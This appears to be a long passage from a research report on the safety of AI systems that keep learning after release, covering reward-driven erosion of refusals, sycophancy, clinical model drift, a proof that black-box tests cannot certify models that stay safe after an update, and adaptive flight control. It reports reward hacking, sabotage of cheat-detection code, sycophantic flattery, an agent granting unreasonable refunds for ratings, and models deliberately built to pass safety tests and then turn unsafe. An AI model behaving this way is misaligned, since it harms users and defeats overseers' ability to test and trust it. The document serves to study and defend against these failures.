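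$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y) = e^{g(y)/\beta}.$$

If $s(y)$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, the probability of a safe answer changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

with the covariance and the average taken over the old model's answers. When reward and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

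Take a model that refuses a certain harmful request 95% of the time. If the reward is for correct mathematics, refusing and complying both earn nothing, and the refusal rate stays at 95%. Now suppose that users reward compliance with 1 and refusal with 0, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. Compliance gets a weight of $e^2$, about 7.4, and refusal a weight of 1. The refusal rate falls to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 7.4} \approx 72\%.$$

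This is Barez's worry about CodeBot in numbers. The learning is on-policy in both cases, and only the reward differs.

Real training also differs from the theory. Absolute-Zero rewards verifiable answers too, but Shao and colleagues saw safety decline, and nobody has fully explained why the results disagree. Cho and colleagues compared their models with supervised models that other teams had trained on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

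Reinforcement learning with a flawed reward can do worse than erode refusals. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic first taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it in coding environments where those cheats worked and which the company had used to train its products. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other situations. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

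### Two products withdrawn after release

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that was meant to improve through conversation, on Twitter in March 2016. In the company's account, *Learning from Tay's Introduction* (2016), Peter Lee wrote that Microsoft had built filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under varied conditions. Within 24 hours a group of users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, and Tay was posting offensive words and images. Microsoft took it offline. Lee wrote that the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

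An earlier Microsoft chatbot, XiaoIce, had about 40 million users in China, and Lee presents its success as a reason for trying the idea in a different culture. XiaoIce's good record did not carry over to Tay on Twitter. However, Tay is weaker evidence about learning than its reputation suggests. Lee did not identify the vulnerability, and press reports traced some of the worst posts to users who told the bot to repeat their words, which requires no lasting change in the system.

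OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was an ordinary release, but it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to the company's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

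Offline evaluations of OpenAI's update looked good, and the small share of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, began restoring the old version three days later, and took about 24 hours to complete the change.

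A system that learns after deployment could have drifted the same way under the same reward, without any new release. More frequent testing would have helped only if a test measured sycophancy.

### When learning restores performance

Models that don't learn after deployment can also become less reliable, and medicine has measured this for longer. In *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from data on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and left them unchanged for the next nine years. The models remained good at ranking patients by risk, but all of them increasingly overestimated the risk. A doctor who treated everyone above a fixed risk threshold would have treated more and more people unnecessarily.

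Updating can correct this. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues tested a model that predicts patients' deaths on records from seven Toronto hospitals. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a version that learned from recent patients whenever a monitor detected a shift in the data performed better than the unchanged version. In *Bayesian Logistic Regression for Online Recalibration and Revision of Risk Prediction Models with Performance Guarantees* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tested two rules that continually revise a risk model for chronic lung disease. Both improved on the fixed model, and the guarantees limit how much worse the revised model can perform, on average, than the original.

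These systems learn from what happened to the patient, while CodeBot and the service agents learn from whether someone was pleased. Death or kidney failure is much closer to what the safety claim is about than approval is. This feedback can still mislead, because a patient the model flags may survive thanks to treatment, and the warning then looks like a false alarm.

### Size, speed and reversibility

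In the memory experiments with only harmless experience, attack success rose by between 2 and 16 percentage points. In the worst cases, with selected training data or a single accepted cheat, unsafe conduct rose by tens of points. These percentages apply to harmful requests and other difficult cases, which may be rare. A two-point rise in accidents across all trips would be 20 times the 0.1% limit claimed for the robot in the previous section. But if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, a 13-point rise in attack success adds about 13 harmful completions per million requests. To judge the risk, a developer also needs to know how often such cases occur, which the experiments don't measure.

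Safety changes at such different speeds across systems that no single testing interval suits them all. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a loss of 1% per generation compounds to about 40% after 50 generations, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. This figure is a calculation, and measured curves rarely show such a steady decline. For the household agents of Zhao and colleagues, most of the damage came early, and then attack success levelled off. A customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues followed for 100 rounds stayed stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. According to its logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. This was one run with ten test queries, but it shows that 50 stable rounds may be weak evidence of safety in the next ten.

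Some changes reverse themselves. In *DoppelVet* (2026), agents rewrote their own programs for ten generations, each building on the last. With monitoring and rollback switched off, safety degraded at some point in 30% of runs but was still degraded at the end in only 8%. When a new check compared each new version with its predecessor before accepting it, those figures fell to 0.4% and zero.

How easily people can undo a change depends largely on where the system stores it. In Vaid's experiments, most of the effect ended with the session. Emptying the coding agent's memory should return its refusal rate to 99.4%, the rate for the same model without memory, but would also erase its useful lessons. A milder remedy, telling the agent to treat its memories as reference only, raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to only 66.9%.

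Retraining the weights has had mixed results. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), restored good behaviour in a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples. Extra safety training after Absolute-Zero raised one model's safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute-Zero. At Anthropic, safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the cheating model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, which a test limited to chats would have missed.

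The surest way to undo changes to a model's weights is to keep a copy of the old weights, as OpenAI did. Rolling back restores the tested model, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned since, and it can't undo the advice users received in the meantime.

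## Can tests before release show how a model will behave after it learns?

A rollback comes after the harm, so developers would rather know before release which models will stay safe as they learn. Their usual evidence is black-box evaluation, in which testers send inputs and judge the outputs without examining the weights. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of such testing can establish whether a model will stay safe once its weights change.

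### Safe now and safe after an update

Bakman and colleagues start from a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden pairs. Each pair consists of an input $x$ and an output $y$ that the model must not give in reply, such as a request for help with a bomb and a set of working instructions. A model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ is aligned if

$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad\text{for every } (x,y) \in \mathcal{O}.$$

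A black-box test can check this. The second definition adds learning. Take some data $V$ and a loss $L$, which measures the model's error on that data. One step of gradient descent, with step size $\alpha$, changes the weights to

$$\theta^{+} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta; V).$$

The model is robustly aligned under $V$ if the updated model still avoids every forbidden pair, whatever the step size. In the notation used earlier, the first definition concerns the state $z_0$ and the second concerns $z_1$. The second definition is a minimal requirement for a system that will learn for months, since it covers only a single step.

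A model can be aligned without being robustly aligned, meaning that it stays aligned after an update. No black-box evaluation can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries. The theorem holds for any non-empty $\mathcal{O}$ and $V$, apart from some exceptional cases. The update data can be unrelated to the forbidden answers, such as a set of spelling exercises.

### Same outputs, different learning

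The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. The smallest example has two weights, which multiply the input one after the other:

$$f(x) = w_2 w_1 x.$$

A balanced model has weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$. A lopsided one has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both return every input unchanged, so no set of test inputs can distinguish them.

Now let both learn from one example, with input 1, target 0, loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$ and step size 0.05. Both models output 1, so both have an error of 1. The gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight, which gives:

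| | Balanced model | Lopsided model |
|---|---|---|
| New $w_1$ | $1 - 0.05 \times 1 = 0.95$ | $10 - 0.05 \times 0.1 = 9.995$ |
| New $w_2$ | $1 - 0.05 \times 1 = 0.95$ | $0.1 - 0.05 \times 10 = -0.4$ |
| New output at $x = 1$ | about 0.90 | about −4.0 |

The balanced model's output moves slightly towards the target, while the lopsided model's output overshoots it by a lot. The lopsided model's large first weight causes a large change in the second weight, then multiplies that change by ten. If the only forbidden outputs were those below −3 for the input 1, both models would pass every test before the update, but only the balanced one would pass afterwards. With weights of 100 and 0.01, the update would change the output to about −499.

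In a full network, Bakman and colleagues write the last layer as a product of two matrices, $W_2W_1$, and insert an invertible matrix $A$ and its inverse:

$$(W_2A)(A^{-1}W_1) = W_2W_1.$$

The matrix $A$ plays the same role as the factor 10 in the two-weight example. Unequal weights in that example can only push the new output below 0.90, but with two or more hidden units, some choice of $A$ will make one step on $V$ produce any desired answer to a given question. This fails only in narrow cases, such as when the model makes no error on $V$ and so has nothing to learn, or when the network's internal representations of $V$ and the forbidden question are exactly perpendicular.

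The definition of robust alignment is very strict because it includes unreasonably large steps. With a step size of 3, even the balanced model's output jumps to 4. But the impossibility result does not depend on large steps, because the proof works for any fixed step size with a suitable choice of matrix.

A second theorem shows that if the hidden layer has $h$ units, a single update can bring out up to $h-1$ chosen forbidden answers at once, so wider networks can contain more forbidden answers that stay hidden until an update.

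Both theorems are about learning that changes a model's weights. Notes in memory reach a language model as part of its input, so a tester who can write to the memory could in principle try every possible set of notes on the same frozen weights, but in practice there are far too many. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a related limit for unchanged models, which is that black-box tests can miss failures that occur only in circumstances the tests rarely sample.

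### Language models that pass and then fail

A mathematical twin of a safe model might be impossible to build at the size of a real language model. Bakman and colleagues therefore trained altered versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, to behave well as released and badly after an update. They then gave the ordinary and altered versions one update on 32 harmless samples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. To see whether the choice of data mattered, they repeated this with other Alpaca samples, Dolly (another set of general instructions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

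The table gives the share of replies that a separate classifier judged safe on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions that played no part in the training:

| Data in the single update | Ordinary Llama | Altered Llama | Ordinary Mistral | Altered Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| The 32 Alpaca samples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
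| Other Alpaca samples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Anyone choosing between the two versions of Mistral on the strength of the first row would have picked the altered one.

The same thing happened with honesty and privacy. A Llama model altered to become dishonest answered 54.9% of trivia questions correctly before the update and 6.2% after it. Another model, which had supposedly forgotten a set of facts about invented authors, revealed none of them before the update and all of them afterwards, while its general knowledge scores hardly changed.

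Mathematics data had little effect in these tests, but it too triggered the change when the team built and updated models with a step size ten times larger. The altered Llama's average harmfulness score on AdvBench, rated from 1 to 5 by a second judge, rose from 1.0 before that update to 4.9 after it.

The construction failed when the step size was ten times smaller than in the table. The altered Llama gave safe replies to only 54% of the AdvBench instructions before the update and 53% after it, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. But the proof holds however small the step size is. In the two-weight example, a step size of 0.0005 still produces an output of −4.0 if the weights are 100 and 0.01. Small steps made these language models harder to build, but they don't guarantee that such a model can't be built.

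More training did not repair the damage either. After 200 steps on the original Alpaca samples, the altered Llama still gave safe replies to only 18.5% of the instructions.

The altered language models do not compute exactly the same function as the ordinary ones, as the twins in the proof do, so a sufficiently thorough test might find a difference. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds such a model can include any fixed benchmark in its training. This is convincing for published benchmarks but less so for questions that an evaluator keeps secret, though the altered models did pass tests on questions they had never seen.

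The claim that larger models can hide more has weaker support. The team varied the number of trainable weights added to a single 3-billion-parameter model and counted how many random sequences it could hide until an update. That count grew roughly in proportion to the number of added weights, as the theorem predicts, but the team did not compare small language models with large ones.

### Do such models arise by accident?

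The theorem shows that tests before release can't rule out failure after an update. It doesn't show how often models that pass the tests will fail. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether hair-trigger models arise naturally. Their ordinary models changed little after one step, which is mild evidence that hair-trigger models are not common.

The fine-tuning experiments in the previous section showed that less extreme cases occur without anyone planning them. A good safety score before fine-tuning doesn't show which models are at risk. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers made models safer with a new training method and then fine-tuned them on 400 harmless conversations. Before fine-tuning, one model looked at least as safe as Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. Afterwards, the harmfulness of its replies to 40 dangerous requests had risen from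 0.09 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama's stayed at 0.12 after the same treatment.

Lopsided weights also occur in real models. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares words by multiplying "query" and "key" matrices, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every output unchanged. Kim (2026) proved in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that none of the standard training methods compensates for this rescaling. Adam, a common method, adjusts each weight's step to the usual size of its gradients. In the two-weight example, the first Adam step moves every weight by 0.05, so the balanced model again arrives at 0.90 and the lopsided one at $9.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.50$, a much smaller gap than before.

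Kim then rescaled matrices in a 124-million-parameter language model partway through training. The edit hardly changed the model's error at the time. After 5,000 more steps, the edited model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 24.6, compared with 20.8 for the unedited model. Ordinary training can produce similar imbalances between matrices without such an edit. In some layers of Pythia 410M, a public research model, the sizes of the query and key matrices drifted apart by a factor of up to about six.

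The experiment confirms that models with the same behaviour can learn differently, but it measured text prediction, not safety. An accidental imbalance makes learning less efficient. Bringing out a particular forbidden answer requires very specific weights, which seem unlikely to arise by chance. The hair-trigger result is therefore most worrying for a company that downloads a model from a source it doesn't trust and lets it keep learning. A developer that trained its own model has more reason to worry about less extreme damage.

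### Testing after trial updates

Bakman and colleagues conclude that certifying a model requires examining its weights, its update rule or its behaviour after an update. Testing behaviour after an update is the simplest option. A developer can copy the model, apply an update of the kind expected in use, and run the usual safety tests on the copy. A single trial step would expose the lopsided two-weight model. The theorem does not rule this out, because the developer is using the weights and the update rule as well as the model's answers.

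Developers of open-weight models already have a reason to test how a model behaves after further training, since anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The results contributed to the decision to release the models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such worst-case tests a necessary step and asks developers to consider the range of models that others could derive from the original.

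In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) offer a standard toolkit for these tests, which covers harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks. They tried nine kinds of modification on 21 open-weight models, with many settings for each. For every model, at least one modification raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while preserving most of the model's general ability. This worst case is the right one to test for a model that strangers will modify, but a company that controls its own update rule can concentrate on the updates it will make.

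The trial data have to resemble the data the model will learn from after release. If a developer had trained the altered Llama only on mathematics problems in the trial, at the step size in the table, the model would have replied safely to 92.3% of the AdvBench instructions and probably passed.

Random sampling helps with this. Suppose a developer draws 300 batches at random from real user data, applies each to a fresh copy of the model, and finds no damage in any of them. By the same calculation as for the warehouse robot, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such batches would do damage. For a product with 1,750 updates a year, that could still mean about 17 harmful updates a year. The result also covers only the first update. The second starts from new weights, and the theorem applies again to those, so the developer would need to simulate long histories of use to learn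 about later updates.

### Examining the weights

Inspecting the weights could give a warning without any trial. In the two-weight example, the gradients are 1 and 1 for the balanced model but 0.1 and 10 for the lopsided one. Another option is to rebalance the weights before learning starts, which turns weights of 10 and 0.1 back into 1 and 1. When Kim rebalanced the edited language model at regular intervals, its final perplexity came within 0.02 of the unedited model's. But equalising the sizes of two matrices cannot undo every matrix $A$ allowed in the proof, and the hair-trigger language models did not rely on rescaling.

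Gradients can mislead when they are used to describe what a model does now. In a second paper, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), Kim rescaled the weights of several models without changing their predictions. In the median test, two of the three components with the highest gradient-based importance rankings dropped out of the top three. Kim recommends scores that ignore such rescaling. But those scores leave out too much to predict what a model will learn, because they would be identical for the balanced and lopsided models. A forecast needs the gradients of the actual weights and the update rule that will use them.

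Another candidate is curvature, which measures how sharply a model's refusals react to small changes in the weights. Low curvature did not ensure stability in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Safety training had lowered curvature by a factor of about 100 across most of the network, yet fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised the attack success rate from almost zero to as much as 85.7%. Curvature in the last layer rose by a factor of 11, but only after the harmless fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a different quantity, which estimates before training how strongly curvature will push the updates into weights that safety depends on. *Skin-Deep* (2026) instead measures signs of fragility in the model's internal activity. Among the initially safe models fine-tuned on harmless data in that study, the one with the lowest fragility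 score ended up the least harmful, which is encouraging but is a single case.

Trial updates and inspection both require access that outside evaluators often lack. A government institute that can only send queries to a company's model can do neither unless the company shares the weights or agrees to update a copy and let the institute test it.

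## What can control theory prove about a controller that keeps learning?

A trial update shows how a model behaves after one change, but a system that keeps learning soon reaches states that nobody has tested. Aircraft engineers met this problem in the 1950s and 1960s, when they began building controllers that adjusted themselves in flight. Their best answer so far is a proof about the update rule that covers every state the rule can reach.

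A flight controller compares the motion the pilot asks for with the motion the sensors measure, then moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. Its gains are the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to that difference. The force of the air on a surface grows with the square of the speed, so a gain that works well at 100 metres per second would be about four times too strong at 200.

### Settings tested in advance and settings found in flight

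The usual solution is gain scheduling. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that engineers choose a finite number of flight conditions, work out a set of gains for each, test every set in simulation and in flight, and store the sets in a table. The flight computer looks up the gains for the current speed, altitude and configuration. Rushby says in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* that an aircraft may have as many as 30 such sets, and that its computer also has to blend smoothly between them. A gain-scheduled controller is a frozen system, although Jacklin calls it partly adaptive. The same flight condition always selects the same gains, so the tests of those gains still apply.

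A table can't cover every case, because a wing can be damaged in infinitely many ways and nobody can test a setting for each. True adaptive control therefore finds its settings in flight, from how the aircraft responds. An early method, the MIT rule, appears near the start of the IEEE Control Systems Society's timeline of the field (2021). It changes each gain in the direction that reduces the squared error, much as training does in a neural network. It came with no general guarantee that the aircraft and its changing gains would be stable together.

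### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. Only the third of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe how it worked in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. High gains made the aircraft respond well, but gains above a critical level would make it oscillate. The MH-96 therefore raised its gains until it detected oscillation in the frequency range where instability would appear, then lowered them, which kept them close to the critical level throughout the flight. Pilots generally rated the third aircraft as highly as the other two or higher, especially during re-entry.

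On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe in the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the electrical system. Management had not required environmental tests of the probe. Warning lights came on, the aircraft slowly yawed to the right, and about three minutes after the arcing began Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later its adaptive controller, the MH-96, entered a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died.

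Barshi and colleagues attribute the aircraft's final destruction to loads from the oscillating surfaces, but the adaptive controller did not start the accident. They also blame the untested probe, a confusing display and a ground crew that kept telling Adams the flight looked good. They note that people already knew the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he changed to manual control and apparently forgot. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

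The third X-15 had completed 64 earlier flights without a crash. By the calculation used for the warehouse robot, that record supports only the claim that fewer than about 4.6% of flights end in a crash, and only for flights like those 64.

Dydek and colleagues simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. Eighty seconds into the flight, they cut the effectiveness of one control surface by 80%, their guess at the effect of the electrical fault. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and spun towards the ground, much as the real one had. Unlike Adams's aircraft, it never came out of the spin. They conclude that the failure had changed the aircraft too much for the MH-96's way of choosing gains to work, and that the design had no proof of stability.

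### A proof for one adaptive gain

Such a proof is short when there is one quantity to control and one gain to learn. Let $x$ be the rate at which the aircraft rolls and $u$ the controller's command. The thing under control, which engineers call the plant, obeys

$$x' = ax + u,$$

where $x'$ is the rate of change of $x$ and $a$ is a constant that nobody knows. If $a$ is 2, any small roll grows about sevenfold every second unless the controller acts. The controller uses a gain $k$ and the pilot's command $r$:

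$$u = -kx + r.$$

The engineers also write down a reference model, which describes how they would like the aircraft to respond:

$$x_m' = -x_m + r.$$

The aircraft would match it exactly if $k$ were $a+1$, but they can't set that value without knowing $a$. So the controller calculates the error $e = x - x_m$ and changes its gain by the rule

$$k' = \gamma e x,$$

where the positive number $\gamma$ sets the speed of learning. If the aircraft is rolling to the right faster than the reference, $e$ and $x$ are both positive, and the controller increases its resistance to rolling.

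Write $\phi = k - a - 1$ for the distance between the gain and its ideal value. Subtracting the reference equation from the plant equation gives

$$e' = (a-k)x + x_m = -e - \phi x.$$

Now combine the two kinds of error, in the motion and in the gain, into one number:

$$V = \frac{e^2}{2} + \frac{\phi^2}{2\gamma}.$$

Since $a$ is constant, $\phi$ changes at the same rate as $k$, and so

$$V' = e e' + \frac{\phi k'}{\gamma} = -e^2 - \phi e x + \phi e x = -e^2.$$

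$V$ can never increase, and $e^2/2$ is at most $V$, so the error can never exceed $\sqrt{2V(0)}$, where $V(0)$ is the starting value of $V$. This holds whatever $a$ is. If the command is bounded, the error also goes to zero. A function that proves stability in this way is called a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The energy of a pendulum slowed by friction is one example.

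The statement "$V$ is no larger than it was at the start" is an invariant, like the limits on the insulin pump's dosing factor. The argument applies to every value of $k$ that the update rule can produce, so nobody has to test the controller at $k = 3$ or $k = 4.5$. The evidence is about the update rule $U$, which learning does not change.

### A bounded error can still be dangerous

Suppose $a = 2$, $\gamma = 1$, the pilot commands no roll, and the gain starts at 0. A gust sets the aircraft rolling at $x = 1.5$. The reference stays at zero, and $x^2 + (k-2)^2$ stays at its initial value of 6.25. The roll rate therefore grows to 2.5 as the gain rises from 0 to 2, then falls to zero as the gain rises to 4.5.

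If $a$ were 10 instead, the same rule would let the roll rate reach about 10.1 before bringing it down. An airframe that breaks at a roll rate of 5 would survive the first case but not the second, though the theorem is true in both. Engineers need at least a range of possible values for $a$ before they can turn the bound into a safety claim.

Faster learning seems to help. With $\gamma = 100$, the peak for $a = 10$ drops to 1.8. But Jacklin reports that high learning rates often make real controllers oscillate, especially with noisy sensors, and that engineers find acceptable rates by trial and error in simulation. Jacklin also notes that a Lyapunov proof does not guarantee that learning is fast enough for the job.

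The gain in the first case ended at 4.5, although the ideal was 3. Once the error has gone, $k'$ is zero and learning stops, whatever the gain is. The derivative of $V$ contains $e$ but not $\phi$, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the gain reaches its ideal value. If the pilot then asks for a steady roll rate of 1, a gain of 4.5 initially steers the aircraft towards 0.4. A steady command is enough to correct the gain in this small example, but more complicated controllers need input that keeps varying, which engineers call persistent excitation. They can add this variation deliberately, but it makes control less smooth.

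The proof also assumes that $a$ is constant. If damage suddenly changes $a$, the proof applies again from that point, but with a new and possibly much higher starting value of $V$. If $a$ keeps changing, $V'$ gains an extra term and may become positive.

### What the equations leave out

Simple equations for an aircraft leave out some of its real behavior, such as the slight delay before a control surface moves. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) studied how the adaptive controllers of the time behaved with such fast, unmodeled dynamics and with disturbances in the measured output. They found that the error equations contained two operators with infinite gain, so a limited disturbance could have an unlimited effect.

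The one-gain controller shows the mechanism. Suppose its sensor reads 0.1 too high and the pilot commands no roll. The controller uses the reading $y = x + 0.1$, so its rule becomes $k' = \gamma y^2$. This is never negative, so the gain can't fall. For $a = 2$, the reading settles near $-0.2/(k-2)$, which shrinks as the gain grows but never reaches zero, so the gain keeps rising slowly.

In the simple plant equation, a high gain does no harm. But if the command also passes through two stages that the engineers left out, each with a lag of 0.1 seconds, a standard stability calculation shows that the aircraft becomes unstable when the gain $k$ exceeds 12.8. From a starting gain of 3, the drift takes just under three hours to reach that limit with $\gamma = 1$, and less than two minutes with $\gamma = 100$. Meanwhile, the measured error shrinks from about 0.2 to below 0.02, so anyone judging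 the controller by its results would see it improving until it failed.

According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's timeline, researchers responded with modified update rules that keep everything bounded when disturbances are bounded. A rule may stop updating the gain when the error is small, pull it back towards a default, or cap it. A cap of 10 would prevent the failure in the example. But to choose 10 rather than 15, the engineer has to know something about the delays left out of the model.

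Dydek and colleagues used this later theory to redesign the X-15's controller, limiting the learned parameters and accounting for how far the control surfaces can move. In simulation, the redesigned controller completed the flight despite the same 80% loss. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. One simulated failure is not enough to support that conclusion, since Adams also had faulty instruments and a heavy workload. The theory also has conditions, and a related proof by Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, requires the commands to vary sufficiently slowly.

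### A learning neural network on an F-15

NASA put a neural network that learned in flight on a heavily modified F-15. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe the design. A conventional controller did most of the work, and the network learned to add corrections when the aircraft stopped responding as expected. Its weights $W$ followed the rule

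$$W' = -G\,(Z B_a + L|Z|W).$$

The first part has the same form as $\gamma e x$, with a learning speed $G$, an error signal $Z$ and a set of inputs $B_a$ built from sensor readings and commands. The second part limits the growth of the weights by pulling them back towards zero. A Lyapunov proof showed that the tracking error and the weights would stay bounded.

The pilot could use a cockpit display to choose a network and a simulated failure, such as a section of the tail locked 4 degrees out of position. NASA did not rely on the proof alone, because the network's processor had no backup and a fault in it could have produced commands unrelated to the equations. The engineers therefore limited what the network could command and set boundaries for each test. The aircraft reverted to conventional control if it rolled faster than 75 degrees per second under the stricter settings, or if it flew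 below 15,000 feet or above 35,000 feet.

### Why certification stalled

An experimental aircraft can fly with test pilots and a control room, but an airliner needs certification. To certify a conventional controller, Rushby explains, engineers prove that it behaves well with a model of the aircraft and show that it has enough margin for dents, dirt and changes in weight. They then check that the software implements the design exactly, and confirm the result in flight. An adaptive controller learns its model in flight, so there is no fixed model to use in the proof, and the software is no longer a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm.

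Rushby's more basic worry is that the controller and the adaptation share one task and could interfere with each other. A gain that is too high makes the aircraft overshoot, and the adaptation may respond to this new error by raising the gain further. In the scalar proof, this interaction appears as the two terms $-\phi e x$ and $+\phi e x$. One is the effect of the wrong gain on the error, the other is the effect of the error on the gain, and the update rule makes them cancel.

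For larger systems, Rushby suggests an argument in two halves. The conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable as long as the adaptation is small, and the adaptation stays small as long as the aircraft is stable. Although each half depends on the other, the argument can work if both conditions hold at the start and neither can fail before the other. But Rushby doubts that anyone can state useful assumptions about damage, and argues that the accidents cited by advocates of adaptive control are mostly reasons to build better aeroplanes. Rushby prefers to use adaptation for fine adjustments, with a simple certified controller ready to take over.

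Jacklin compared adaptive control with the guidelines in DO-178B, the standard for airborne software at the time. Only six of the 25 items looked harder to satisfy for adaptive software, but these included its requirements, verification plan and test cases. For a conventional controller, engineers specify a gain margin, which is the factor by which the gain could rise before the aircraft became unstable. For the delayed aircraft in the example, the margin is about 4.3 when the gain is 3 and about 1.3 when it is 10, so a controller that keeps changing its gain has no single margin to certify.

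Simulation also has limits. Testing every combination of three parameters at five values each takes 125 runs, but testing ten parameters this way takes almost ten million. Certifiers also like critical functions to run on two systems built in different ways, so that each can check the other. Two adaptive controllers may adapt differently before reaching the same result, so a disagreement before then would not show that either was faulty. Jacklin expected high-fidelity simulation to become a more practical basis for certification than Lyapunov proofs, partly because few engineers outside control theory understand the proofs.

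Eight years later, *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found no general solution. Wilkinson and colleagues traced the difficulty to the fact that safety assurance depends on engineers being able to specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. They thought it was extremely difficult to decide how the software standard applies to adaptive systems in general, but possible to do so for a particular system. They therefore worked through the standard's objectives for one example, and recommended starting with the safety requirements of the whole aircraft system, not just its software. Adaptive control was already used in industrial plants and missile guidance, but not in civil aviation.

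### Reinforcement learning on a passenger aircraft

A team from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology has since flown a controller that learns by reinforcement learning. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 trials on a Cessna Citation II in November 2022 and August 2023. The controller started each trial with no model of the aircraft. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, preset movements of the control surfaces let it estimate how the aircraft responded. It then learned to follow commanded pitch or roll rates.

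In the first ten trials, the controller learned in separate phases and then kept its settings fixed, and five of these trials failed. In two of the five, the learned model had the wrong sign for the effect of the controller's commands. The scalar proof excludes this by assumption, because in its plant equation a positive $u$ pushes $x$ up. In the other 11 trials learning continued throughout, and all 11 succeeded, including one with the landing gear down and two with the flaps extended. The team had used the earlier trials to find good settings, so this result does not show that continuous learning is safer. Eleven successes in 11 trials are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 24%, at 95% confidence.

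After each trial, the team reset everything the controller had learned, so the flights provide little evidence about slow drift like that of the creeping gain. The pilots also set the flaps and landing gear before the learning began rather than during it.

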